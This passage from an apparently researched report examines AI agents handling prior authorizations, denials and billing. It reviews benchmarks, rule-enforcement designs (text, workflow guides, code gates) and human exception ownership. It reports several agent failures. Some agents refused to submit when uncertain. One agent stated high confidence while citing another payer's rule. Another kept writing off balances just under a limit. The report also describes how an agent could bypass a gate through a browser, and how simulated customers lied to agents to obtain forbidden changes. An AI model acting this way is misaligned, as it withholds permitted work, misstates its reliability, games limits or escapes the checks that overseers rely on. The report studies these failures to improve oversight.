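| Workflow completion | 23.3% | It never took a required final action |
| Stuck or abstained | 15.6% | It ran out of time, looped, closed the case early or refused to act |
| Policy compliance | 13.2% | It misread a rule, usually the literal text of a criterion |
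| Tool use | 10.7% | It used the software tools incorrectly |
| Test software | 1.0% | The fault lay outside the agent |
| Hallucination | 0.8% | It invented information |

The 13.2% for policy compliance understates how often agents got a rule wrong, because it covers misreading a policy but not misapplying it. Reading "six weeks" as "six visits" is a misreading. Chen and colleagues count an agent that reads the criterion correctly but accepts five weeks of therapy as six under clinical reasoning. The shares also pool strong and weak agents, so they do not describe the best one.

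*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents that use the ordinary screens of a hospital record system, two payer portals and a fax service. It has 60 tasks on prior authorization, 60 on denials and appeals, and 15 on orders for medical equipment. These 135 tasks are divided into 1,698 subtasks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of its subtasks. Claude Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's computer-use software, had the highest task success rate at 36.3%, and it completed 25.0% of the denials and appeals tasks.

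A different agent, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's software, had the highest subtask success rate, 82.8%. In Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026), Nigam Shah, one of the benchmark's authors, calls the difference between the two headline figures "almost a 50% drop". The drop for GPT-5.4 alone was larger, because it completed only 26.7% of whole tasks.

### Why step accuracy misleads

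An average HealthAdminBench task has about 13 subtasks. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 82.8% chance on each, it would finish such a task with probability

0.828¹³ ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

It actually finished 26.7%, about three times as many. One explanation is that errors cluster. An agent that overlooks a document early loses several later subtasks as a result, while other tasks have no errors. Varying task lengths also account for some of the difference, since the same formula gives 39% for a task with five subtasks. GPT-5.4 also passed 96.1% of subtasks that involved finding information but only 66.2% of those that required a final action, such as submitting a form or choosing how to handle a denial.

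Repeated attempts in χ-Bench show the clustering more directly. On the 25 utilization-management tasks, the published rates for Opus 4.6 imply that it succeeded all three times on ten tasks, failed all three times on fourteen, and succeeded once on the remaining one. If each attempt had independently had the 41.3% average chance of success, the agent would have succeeded all three times on only about two tasks. Repeating the work, or having several copies of the agent vote, would not have helped with the fourteen tasks it always failed. The agent was less predictable on care-management tasks, succeeding at least once on twelve but all three times on only one.

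A hospital therefore cannot estimate how many cases an agent will complete by multiplying together the vendor's accuracy figures for each step. It has to count the cases completed from start to finish, separately for each type of case, and run each test case more than once.

Bedi and colleagues also read the runs of Opus 4.6 to find out why it failed. It often discovered too late that a payer's form required something from the hospital record, and it rarely went back for it. It avoided downloading and uploading files. The test software gave it a scratch space for notes, but it often failed to write down details it needed later. This is a reason to have the workflow software save facts to the case record automatically.

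Agents did much worse when they handled many cases in one session. Chen and colleagues gave two agents all 25 tasks in a domain at once, and success fell to 3.8%. In the runs they inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at the same time. Giving each case its own run and record avoids that problem. In another test, GPT-5.5 played both the clinic and the payer on 23 authorization tasks, and no case passed every check on both sides. Some insurers already use their own voice agents to respond to providers' voice agents.

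Newer models score higher on HealthAdminBench. Steel's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a leaderboard updated on June 12, lists 51.9% for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the test itself for the launch of Mythos 5, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated June 9. The agents had instruction files for each portal and made one attempt at each task, and Opus 4.8 graded the written answers. Under the same conditions, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2%, completing nine fewer tasks than the two leaders. The conditions in April were different, so the rise from 36.3% can't be attributed to better models alone.

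The setup can matter more than the model. In the researchers' own test software, Opus 4.6's score rose from 14.8% to 51.9% when it received a structured list of on-screen items instead of a screenshot. Real portals often don't provide such a list. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since replaced the models tested in both benchmarks, so the scores are more useful for understanding how agents fail than for estimating how often they would fail in December 2026.

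### Rules as text

Chen and colleagues tested how much their handbook helped by removing parts of it and running GPT-5.5 again. Without the domain handbook, which describes how each role does its work, success on utilization management, the payer reviewer's task, fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. Removing the library of medical reference material barely changed the result.

On authorizations, GPT-5.5 did modestly better with both parts of the handbook removed than with either one alone removed. With one part left, the agent checked exhaustively and refused to submit when it was uncertain. With neither part, it submitted the request, and the benchmark accepted it. All of these handbooks were trimmed, so the comparison does not show that an agent works better without rules. Refusing may even be sensible when an agent has only some of the rules. But a real request has a deadline, so a hospital must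 treat a refusal as an exception and pass it to someone.

An agent that searches a handbook can also retrieve another organization's rule. The November 2026 study *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* tested an agent on synthetic claims from fictional payers. In its worked example, the claim covered a knee prosthesis and a biologic drug, and nobody had requested authorization. The document store had no authorization rule from this payer for those services. The agent mentioned the gap, relied on general guidance, and cited a document belonging to three other payers, but still rated its overall confidence at 0.87 out of 1.

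Checking the citations would not have caught this. Across 100 reports, 214 of 216 citations pointed to passages that the search had returned, but a genuine passage may still not govern the claim. A safer design uses the payer, plan, service code and date in the rule record to select the rule before the model reads anything. If that lookup finds nothing, the case becomes an exception, however confident the agent is.

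The wording of the rules also matters. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an agent at the bank BMO that checks pay stubs, tax forms and other documents in mortgage applications. The study compared several ways of preparing the agent's rules, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 210 cases kept out of the preparation.

| What the agent received | Cases solved in at least one of three tries |
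|---|---|
| The bank's policies, in its prompt | 21.0% |
| Procedures that a model wrote from the policies | 23.3% |
| The same procedures after experts edited them | 60.0% |
| Procedures revised once from a batch of failures | 65.7% |
| Procedures revised by AutoSkill, an earlier automatic method | 71.0% |
| Procedures revised by ESCROW | 80.0% |

The bank had written its policies for human auditors, who know which edge cases matter and that a figure has to come from the document. Shu and colleagues attribute the poor results in the first two rows to policies that left such things unstated. ESCROW adds them by learning from mistakes. Several copies of a model each read a batch of failed cases and propose changes to the procedures. The software discards changes that too few copies proposed, a model rewrites the procedures, and the new version has to pass a test. For every category of case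 *c*, its success rate must satisfy

new rate(*c*) ≥ 0.95 × starting rate(*c*).

A gain on routine documents therefore cannot hide a large loss on difficult ones. In one run, this test rejected four of nine candidate versions. The software also saves cases that earlier updates fixed and tests a sample of them each time. Success on old cases fell from 85.7% to 70% over four rounds of updates without the saved cases, but stayed near 84% with them.

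The scores are more lenient than those of χ-Bench, because one success in three tries is enough. In daily work, nobody knows which of the three answers is right. Even by this standard, the agent failed 37% of the edge cases that the policies do not explicitly cover. Learning rules from failures is also risky, since an edit that fixes several cases may depart from what the policy means. ESCROW links each procedure to its policy clause and records every change in readable form, so the rule owner can review the edit before release. The edit should need the same approval as any other new rule version.

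Rules written as text are quick to change, but they use many input tokens (word fragments) because the model rereads them on every case. BMO's agent used about 349,000 input tokens per case with ESCROW's procedures and 376,000 with the original policies. An alternative is to train the model on examples. Bedi and colleagues trained the open model Qwen 3.5 on 100 of their tasks, and its success rate on the other 35 rose by 23 percentage points to 40%. Training suits stable skills, such as operating a portal, better than it suits payer criteria, because nobody can look up a rule's effective date in a model's weights or replace a single rule there overnight.

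### A guide that tracks each case

According to Steel, agents in the HealthAdminBench researchers' software scored above 90% when the prompt gave them the exact steps for the task. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what to do next. No hospital can write such a prompt for every case, but a workflow guide can give the agent the next step as the case proceeds.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, built one for customer service and published it in August. It works as follows:

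1. Before any case begins, a model converts the written policy into a graph. Each node contains a step and the condition that satisfies it, and people check the graph against the policy.
2. Whenever the customer writes, a second model called the verifier reads the conversation, the tool results and the stored position of each open request.
3. The verifier moves along the graph to the first step that the evidence does not satisfy. Facts about eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them, so the customer's word is not enough.
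4. The agent receives that step as guidance, and ordinary code saves the new position.
5. If the agent tries to make a change that the graph does not yet allow, the software removes the attempt and runs the verifier again.

Kang and colleagues tested it on simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table shows the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

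| Method | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text only | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| Fixed code checks (ToolGuard) | 52.0% | not tested | not tested |
| A model checks each proposed change (PolicyGuard) | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The average across the three areas rose from 42% with policy text to 62% with the guide. About 70% of the gain came from telecom and most of the rest from airline, while the small retail difference was not statistically significant. Telecom support involves long sequences in which the agent must diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and verify the result. Authorizations also have a required order, so they probably resemble telecom more than retail, but the study did not include healthcare.

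The benefit came from combining an explicit procedure, the graph, with a separate program that kept track of it, the verifier. When Kang and colleagues put the graph in the agent's instructions and removed the verifier, the agent completed no more of the permitted changes than with plain policy text. In retail, its overall score dropped from 57.5% to 35.0% on a smaller set of tasks. A verifier that worked from the policy text without a graph also did worse than the full system.

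The study also explains formally why checking only important actions is not enough. Even a perfect checker can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure only if it runs before the action takes effect at every point where the agent could first depart from the procedure. Suppose a payer's rules require the agent to ask a clinic for missing records before it refers a case to a physician. Skipping that request departs from the procedure even if the agent's final denial turns out to be justified, and a checker that examines only the denial runs too late to prevent it.

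PolicyGuide does not meet this condition either, and Kang and colleagues describe it as advisory. The verifier runs mainly when the customer writes, so the agent can go wrong between messages. The software blocks an unauthorized change once but lets an immediate repeat through. The verifier is also a language model and can misjudge a step, and if it crashes, the agent continues without it. In an audit of 160 telecom runs, 56.2% reached the right result with every required step in order, compared with 17.5% for an agent that had only the text. Simulated customers who lied to obtain forbidden changes succeeded in 8.7% of attempts against the guided agent and 20.0% against the unguided one.

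The guide cost about $0.40 per conversation in model fees, not counting the work of checking the graph. It may also help stronger agents less. On the airline tasks it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72% to 78%, the same gain as PolicyGuard. A hospital should test on its own cases whether the guide still helps the models of late 2026 before paying for a verifier on each case.

### Code that blocks a step

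Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that no prompt can guarantee that an agent will follow its rules. Some parts of a workflow must happen exactly as specified, such as repeating a step for every document or running a check before a submission. A model samples its decisions from a probability distribution, so a written rule can make the right decision more likely but not certain. The risk of error accumulates over a long task, and a better model reduces that risk without removing it. Qi and colleagues conclude that an ordinary program should control the order of steps and call the model only where the work needs reasoning.

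The logic is sound, but an error rate above zero could still be low enough for a particular task, and only measurement can settle that. The reported measurements concern general computer use. On three areas of the OSWorld test, the program with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.8%, while the public leaderboard listed the model alone at 72.1%. This is evidence that program control helps an agent finish tasks, but the test did not measure whether the agent followed rules.

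The claim-denial study used prompts to enforce one rule and code to enforce another. The prompts asked for plain language, but only 23 of 100 reports were free of technical jargon. A program removed payer names, claim numbers and other identifiers from the same reports, and none of the 280 found in the drafts remained. The two rules differ in difficulty, and pattern scanners did the counting, so they would have missed any identifier that matched no pattern. Still, the researchers drew the natural conclusion that code should enforce the terminology too.

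For the MRI request, a program that controls the steps might look like this in simplified form:

```
rule = find_rule(payer, plan, service, request_date)
if rule is None:
    pause("No rule found")
facts = ask_model(chart, "therapy dates, serious conditions")
if not all_facts_have_sources(facts, chart):
    pause("Fact not found in chart")
if facts.serious or weeks(facts.therapy) >= rule.min_weeks:
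    submit()
else:
    hold()
```

Each `pause` stores the case and ends the run. The program cannot submit a request without a rule, and it will never treat three weeks as four. It calls the model once, to read the chart.

Most of the difficult judgment happens in that one call. Code can compare a number with a limit, but it cannot decide whether a doctor who wrote "infection unlikely" still suspects an infection. Clinical reasoning was the largest category of failure in χ-Bench, and most of those failures would pass a gate that checks only whether the fields are complete.

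Gates can also stop legitimate work. In single attempts on the airline tasks, an agent with ToolGuard's fixed checks correctly handled 96.9% of the tasks that involved a forbidden change, compared with 86.5% for the unguarded agent. But it completed only 21.2% of the permitted changes, compared with 43.3% for the unguarded agent. Another gate might do better, since this test covered one product in one area. A hospital should still measure both rates, because a valid request held by a gate can miss its deadline.

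Some wrong actions satisfy every formal check. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an agent, instructed to retain customers, that gives a 15% discount to a customer who asked to cancel a subscription. The discount is within the limit and the data are in the right format. Similarly, a hospital's agent could write off a $180 balance under a $200 limit even though the payer's letter invites a corrected claim.

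The article recommends comparing the proposed action with evidence from outside the model. A simple classifier could check whether the payer's letter invites a correction, and if it does, the software would stop the write-off. It also proposes monitoring totals over time to detect an agent that keeps writing off balances just below the limit. The article presents these as design advice and does not measure how many errors they catch.

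### Choosing among text, guides and code

| Method | What it guarantees | Main costs | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as text | Nothing, though good text raises the success rate | The model reads the text on every case; staff must test again after each change of model | Criteria that need interpretation |
| Workflow guide | A stored position for each case; compliance still depends on a model's judgment | Extra model calls, and checking the graph against the policy | Long procedures with a required order |
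| Code gate | No action that fails its condition, if every route passes through it | Writing and maintaining the checks; valid cases that it blocks | Dates, amounts, required documents and permissions |

The condition in the last row is easy to overlook. A gate on the hospital's interface to a payer doesn't work if the agent can bypass it by logging in to the payer's website through a browser. The gate's software should therefore hold the credentials and send each submission itself, so that the agent can only propose one.

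Most hospitals will need all three methods within one workflow, so it is best to choose a method for each rule separately. A rule belongs in code if a program can use stored facts to decide whether an action satisfies it. Examples include appeal deadlines, write-off limits and required final actions. Failures to complete the workflow made up 23.3% of the failures in χ-Bench, and a program can detect them by checking the log for the submission. A guide is worthwhile when the order of many steps matters and the next step depends on the result of the last, as when a payer asks for more records and then offers a call with its physician.

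The agent's remaining job is to interpret the text. For each fact, it should return the supporting passage from the chart, so that code can confirm the passage exists and a specialist can check the agent's reading in doubtful cases. A later section covers how doubtful or costly a case must be before it stops.

Using several methods makes rules harder to maintain, because the same rule may appear in a handbook page, a graph and a gate. Suppose the payer reduces the therapy requirement from six weeks to four and staff update only the gate. The agent still reads six weeks in the handbook and delays a request that the gate would accept. If the payer later returns to six weeks and staff update only the handbook, the gate will accept a request with only four weeks of therapy. All three forms should carry the version number of the rule record they came from, and staff should release them together.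 The software can then block a case from starting when the numbers differ.

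## Naming the person who answers for exceptions

When software blocks a case because the handbook and the gate have different rule versions, someone has to confirm the right version, an engineer has to release it, and a nurse may have to handle the patient's request by hand in the meantime. The exception owner's job is to watch the whole case, because if nobody does, the hospital can miss the payer's deadline even when each person does their part properly.

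### Four roles in one case

| Role | Answers for | In the MRI case |
|---|---|---|
| Exception owner | The case, until it is closed | Makes sure the request reaches the payer in time, whoever does the work |
| Rule owner | The content of the rule | Confirms that the payer now requires four weeks of therapy |
| Technical owner | The agent's software, access and testing | Finds out why the handbook still said six weeks and repairs the release |
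| Specialist | The judgment on a paused case | Decides whether a doctor who wrote "infection unlikely" still suspects one |

A small clinic cannot find four people for every kind of case, but one person can safely combine some of these roles. A senior coder can both own and decide coding exceptions. A nurse who approves the authorization criteria can also decide individual cases under them, as long as any change to the criteria goes through the usual approval and doesn't happen in the middle of a case.

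The technical owner and the exception owner should be different people. An engineer who closes failed cases also controls the evidence of the failure, and can record a software fault as an unusual patient case. If the same engineer also approves the rules, nobody independent checks whether the code matches the policy.

An appeal needs a specialist who did not make the first decision. Federal rules for plans that integrate Medicare and Medicaid, reproduced by CustomsMobile, apply this principle to grievances, which are complaints about how the plan has treated a member. The person who decides a grievance cannot have taken part in an earlier level of review or be a subordinate of someone who did. A small department can easily forget the second condition, since its only other qualified reviewer may report to the person who made the first decision.

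Manatt's *AI Agents as the GLP-1s of the Health System?* describes an April 2026 conference where several health systems said they were exploring ways to make the heads of clinical and administrative areas more accountable for the AI tools their areas use. This would place responsibility close to the people who know the work, but each department would still have to decide who answers for individual cases.

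### Assigning owners before the agent starts

A hospital should settle ownership before the agent takes its first case:

1. Sort exceptions into classes by the knowledge and authority needed to resolve them. Sorting them by the software component that failed tends to send medical questions to engineers.
2. Name an owner and a deputy for each class, and have both accept the role in writing.
3. List what the owner may do without asking anyone, such as calling the payer, booking a physician's time or stopping the agent from taking more cases of that class.
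4. Set one time limit for accepting an exception and another for resolving it.
5. Name the person who receives the case when a limit passes.
6. Check the list whenever someone on it changes jobs, and at fixed intervals as well.

The table shows how a mid-sized hospital might fill in the list. The limits are illustrative, and each hospital has to set its own.

| Class of exception | Owner; deputy | Who decides | Owner's authority | Accept within | Then goes to |
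|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule found, or two rules conflict | Authorization manager; senior authorization nurse | Rule owner | Hold similar requests; ask the payer for a ruling | 4 hours | Revenue cycle director |
| Unclear medical facts | Lead authorization nurse; second nurse | Nurse or physician | Call the ordering doctor; book a physician's time | 1 hour if urgent, otherwise 1 day | Physician adviser |
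| Denial that the hospital may appeal | Denials manager; senior analyst | Coder or physician | File the appeal; request records from any department | 1 day | Revenue cycle director |
| Balance above the write-off limit | Billing manager; senior biller | Finance director | Stop the write-off; reopen the claim | 2 days | Chief financial officer |
| Agent or interface failure | Authorization manager; senior authorization nurse | Technical owner, for the repair only | Move affected cases to manual work | 1 hour | Chief information officer |

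In the last row, an operational manager owns the exception even though the fault is technical. The engineer repairs the interface, and the manager makes sure the 30 requests delayed by the fault still go out by fax.

Time limits should work backward from the outside deadline:

latest handover = deadline − time to decide − time to send − safety margin.

Suppose an appeal is due 60 days after a denial. If the physician needs 10 days to write the letter, the staff need 3 to assemble and send the file, and the hospital wants 5 in reserve, the case must reach the physician by day 42. The software should warn the denials manager well before then, because a reminder on day 55 would leave too little time for a careful appeal.

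A limit set in working hours can use up all the time available for an urgent request. If a payer receives a request at 4 p.m. on a Friday and has 72 hours to answer, its answer is due at 4 p.m. on Monday. An owner with one working day to accept the exception could wait until then without breaking any internal rule. Urgent classes of exception need limits in clock hours and a named person on call at the weekend.

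An owner's absence needs the same planning. The hospital's influenza alert twice failed to run because the named employee was on leave and had no working substitute. A deputy needs the owner's software permissions as well as copies of the messages. Before a planned absence, the owner should hand over each open case with its next deadline and anything already promised to the payer or patient, and remain responsible for it until the deputy accepts it. If the owner suddenly falls ill, the owner's manager must be able to transfer the cases.

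Escalation should move the case to someone who can do something the previous person could not. A second reminder to an overloaded nurse doesn't help, but a director can take a physician off other work. The record should keep the earlier owner's name and why the time limit passed, because a type of case that escalates every week probably has too few staff or a bad rule. The last person in the chain must not be able to pass the case on. If that person fails to act, a hospital may still have a fallback, such as filing a brief appeal to preserve the right to appeal where the payer accepts further records later. A payer has fewer options because many laws, described below, forbid it to let software deny care by default.

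### A name, a queue or a committee

Many hospitals distribute work through a shared queue so that any free employee can take the next case, one person's illness doesn't stop the work, and the load evens out. But everyone on the team can reasonably assume that a colleague will take the hard case at the bottom. If the team counts closed cases per person, each member also has a reason to leave it there.

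Naming one person removes that uncertainty but creates a bottleneck when that person is busy or away. Much of the procedure above is meant to limit the resulting delays. The case for assigning exceptions to a named person instead of a queue rests on this reasoning and on the experience of managers such as Mount Sinai's Brown, so a hospital that adopts named owners should count missed deadlines before and after the change.

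A shared queue and a named owner can work together. The hospital can keep the queue for distributing work and make its supervisor the owner of each case until a colleague accepts it, so that no case ever belongs to the whole team. This also gives the supervisor a reason to look at the oldest cases first.

A committee suits questions that will recur, such as how the hospital should read an ambiguous policy, because several kinds of expertise matter and a few days' delay does little harm. It is a poor owner for a single case with a deadline because it acts only when it meets. Some laws do let a group decide a single case. Maryland's insurance code, as published by Counsel Stack, allows either a physician or a panel of other appropriate reviewers to make an adverse decision. Even then, one person can own the case and make sure the panel meets in time.

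### What the software should record and refuse

The ownership record belongs in the case record. This sample continues the invented MRI example, in which a patient's scan is booked for September 18.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exception and class | Handbook and gate carry different versions of LUMBAR-MRI; conflicting rules |
| Opened | September 8, 2026, 9:10 a.m. |
| Owner | P. Lindqvist, authorization manager; accepted at 10:40 a.m. |
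| Deputy | J. Harmon, senior authorization nurse |
| Who decides | The rule owner, by name, with job title and any license |
| Outside deadline | Send by September 11, because the payer may take seven days |
| Next limit | Decision by noon on September 10, or the case goes to the revenue cycle director |
| Transfers | None |
| The agent's part | Read the chart and drafted the request; decided nothing |
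| Closure | Empty until someone enters the outcome, the reason and the rule version used |

The time of acceptance matters because sending someone a message does not prove that they know about the case. Until someone accepts the exception, the software should treat it as unassigned and keep the escalation clock running.

Software can also refuse to proceed without an owner, but the refusal has to come early enough. If the agent fails on Friday and the software then declines to open an exception because the owner has resigned, the case has nowhere to go. The check should run before the agent starts, with a fallback for changes during the case:

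```
def start_case(case):
    for kind in possible_exceptions(case):
        if not (active(owner(kind)) and active(deputy(kind))):
            return send_to_staff(case, "No owner for " + kind)
    run_agent(case)

def open_exception(case, kind):
    person = first_available(owner(kind), deputy(kind),
                             duty_director)
    save(case, kind, person, accept_by=limit(case, kind))
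    notify(person)
```

Here `active` means the person still works at the hospital and has accepted the role. The second function looks up the names again, because a case's owner can leave the job before the case closes. Neither function can verify that the owner will do the work.

Some commercial software already requires someone to be accountable for the agent itself. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, now generally available, gives each agent an identity with its own permissions, much as an employee has an account. Microsoft's documentation defines a "sponsor" as a business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions such as whether to keep it. An "owner" is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials. Creating an agent identity requires at least one sponsor, while owners are optional.

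The requirement can be met without anyone choosing an accountable individual. If a person creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the software generally makes that person the sponsor, so a developer can become the accountable business representative by leaving a field blank. A group can also be a sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights, and one agent can have up to 100 sponsors. Another Microsoft page, *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, describes the sponsor as "a human user who is accountable". A group of 40 people does not fit that description, but the software accepts it. A hospital that uses the product should require at least one individual sponsor and remove the default.

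Its handling of departures is a more useful model. When a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, Microsoft can automatically email the sponsor's manager and fellow sponsors, and a Microsoft update adds a task that transfers the sponsorship to the manager. Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to the product's documentation, also lists policies that require a minimum number of sponsors and make them reconfirm their agents periodically. The workflow software could reassign exceptions when the same events occur.

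A sponsor can disable an agent but cannot turn it back on. Microsoft's page used to list enabling among the sponsor's powers too, but Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) recorded a correction in September. This arrangement suits exceptions because a billing manager who sees the agent writing off good claims should be able to stop it at once, and the technical owner should find the cause before restarting it. But disabling the agent's identity stops all of its work, including cases that were going well, so the exception owner also needs a switch in the workflow software that stops one class of case.

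The sponsor answers for the agent as a whole, so the workflow software still has to assign each exception separately.

### Who may lawfully decide

An exception owner at a hospital can usually choose any qualified colleague to decide a case, but at a payer the law often restricts that choice, especially for denials.

Before a Medicare Advantage plan refuses care, in whole or in part, as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted license, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*. Whiteford Taylor Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations* explains that the reviewer must also have expertise suited to the service in question. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each plan to employ a medical director, a licensed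 physician responsible for the clinical accuracy of all such decisions. One director cannot follow thousands of open cases, so individual cases still need their own owners.

California's SB 1120, chaptered on September 28, 2024 (Plural Policy, 2024), applies a similar limit to state-regulated health plans and insurers. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or a licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues must make that decision. LegiPlex's *Health care coverage* describes the same two groups in its digest of California law.

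Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions during 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes the duties in Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington, and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) contains the text of Colorado's law. The table covers the main rules on who makes coverage decisions.

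| Rule | Who must decide or review | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations | A licensed professional with suitable expertise reviews the denial before the plan issues it | In force |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or competent licensed professional decides | In force since January 1, 2025 |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or health professional denies, after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | In force since June 11, 2026 |
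| Iowa HF 2635 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes denials and downgrades | In force since July 1, 2026 |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | A competent licensed professional reviews and approves the denial | From January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A qualified person or review organization conducts a review in which a clinical peer takes part | From January 1, 2027 |
| Utah SB 319 | The person who denies must exercise independent medical judgment | From January 1, 2027 |
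| Illinois SB 3114 | A person reviews every decision to pay a claim under a cheaper code | From January 1, 2028 |

Alabama's 2026 law, in force since October 1, focuses on disclosure and on the use of each patient's own history. Among earlier laws that remain relevant, Arizona's HB 2175 requires a health care provider to review a claim or request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

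These laws mostly restrict refusals, and Colorado's expressly allows AI to assist with expedited approvals. A payer can therefore let its agent approve clear cases and send every proposed medical denial to a clinician. Payers need to be more careful with delays, because Iowa's law also prevents AI from being the sole basis for delaying a request on grounds of medical necessity. A payer's lawyers should decide whether an agent that holds a request until more records arrive is delaying it under that law, and the exception owner should treat a long hold as a decision that needs a clinician.

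Some of the laws also specify what the ownership record must contain. Washington requires insurers to disclose the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw a denial, and to report the share of their denials that AI aided. Maryland requires quarterly reports on whether AI played a part in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association (AMA). Colorado requires payers that use AI to disclose their oversight process and their reviewers' qualifications, and to keep audit logs. A payer could not meet these requirements by recording only "reviewed by staff".

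According to KFF, these state laws generally do not apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with employer insurance. Members of those plans have a federal right to a "full and fair" review, but no guidance yet explains what this means when AI is involved. Medicaid managed care rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make denials but do not specifically mention AI. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override many state AI laws, and in May KFF described the fate of these consumer protections as an open question. None of these rules cover a hospital's own decisions, such as giving up an appeal, so only the hospital's internal limits protect the money at stake or the patient's chance of care.

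The European Union's AI Act comes closer to describing a workable owner. Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for healthcare services, and systems that set prices or assess risk in health insurance. A private insurer's agent that only processes claims may fall outside that list. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for this duty, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it to as late as December 2027. An organization with European operations should confirm the current date before treating the duty as binding.

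### When the owner takes the blame

A person whose name is on every exception is also easy to blame for failures that began elsewhere. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the responsibility and protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the technology.

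Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. Workers had accidentally left backup valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

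Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that clogged that night and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The presidential commission identified such systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

The parallel with an exception owner is close. Suppose an insurer's agent drafts 200 denials a day and one physician has to approve them in four hours, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The insurer can show regulators a license number beside every denial. If a patient comes to harm, the record names the physician who approved the denial but not the executive who allowed four hours for the task.

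People often argue, rightly, that whoever owns a decision needs authority, information and time when making it. At Three Mile Island, the operators had the authority to override the automatic system, but they lacked correct information and had to act amid many alarms. Authority by itself made things worse, and better instruments would probably have helped. But better conditions for the operators would not have addressed what managers had decided about maintenance weeks earlier, which no operator on the night shift could change.

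An exception owner needs some control over what reaches them. Suppose 40 exceptions arrive each day and each takes 15 minutes to handle. That is 10 hours of work, but the owner has only 5 hours a day, so 100 cases are waiting after a five-day week. The owner can halve the time spent on each case or let deadlines pass, and either choice will look like personal failure in the record. If the owner can stop the agent from taking new cases of that class, the director will see the shortage while there is still time to add staff. The software should also log the owner's request for help and the answer, so that investigators can later see who knew about the shortage.

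Before launch, the hospital can go through likely failures and ask who could have prevented each one:

- If the gate applied a badly encoded rule, the rule owner approved it and the technical owner released it.
- If the agent omitted a contrary note from the summary, the technical owner answers for the testing, and the specialist only if the full chart was available and there was time to read it.
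- If the owner accepted a case and then ignored it, the exception owner is at fault.
- If the owner had reported a backlog and received no help, the responsibility belongs to the director who refused.

If most of the answers name the exception owner for things that person could neither see nor change, the hospital has created a role that absorbs blame for the system's failures, and it should redefine that role.

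An organization keeps some legal responsibility regardless of whom its internal list names. CMS holds Medicare Advantage plans responsible for making sure their algorithms comply with coverage rules, as quoted in the Heart Rhythm Society's *CMS Releases FAQs on Medicare Advantage Plan Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Pillsbury, California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither rule stops an employer from disciplining the employee closest to the problem, and AB 316 could increase the temptation to do so.

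Elish's objection is a good reason to refuse the role when it comes without these powers, but a weaker reason to leave exceptions unassigned. If no one owns an exception, a missed appeal harms the patient and the staff nearest the case can still be blamed. Even an owner with enough authority, information and time may trust the agent too readily, which a later section discusses.

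## Choosing which cases pause

Before the agent starts work, a hospital has to choose its triggers, the conditions that send a case to the pause point. Every pause delays the case and takes a specialist's time, and if there are too many triggers, cases arrive faster than specialists can decide them. But a case that doesn't pause depends on the agent being right, so having too few triggers leads to serious mistakes that nobody sees in time.

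### Six triggers

| Trigger | Example | How the software detects it | Need for model judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | A $20,000 claim with a doubtful code | The cost test below | None for the amount; the error rate may draw on the model's confidence |
| Irreversible act | Writing off a balance or withdrawing an appeal | A list of such acts that staff maintain | None |
| Contradictory evidence | The order names the left knee and the imaging report the right | Comparison of fields, documents and repeated answers | None for fields; needed for free text |
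| Conflicting rules | Two payer policies of equal rank give opposite instructions | An overlap check on the rules in force | None for encoded rules; needed for text |
| No applicable rule | A new drug without published criteria | A lookup by payer, plan, service and date that returns nothing | None |
| Decision reserved by law | A payer's denial on grounds of medical necessity | The type of action, and the state or program | None |

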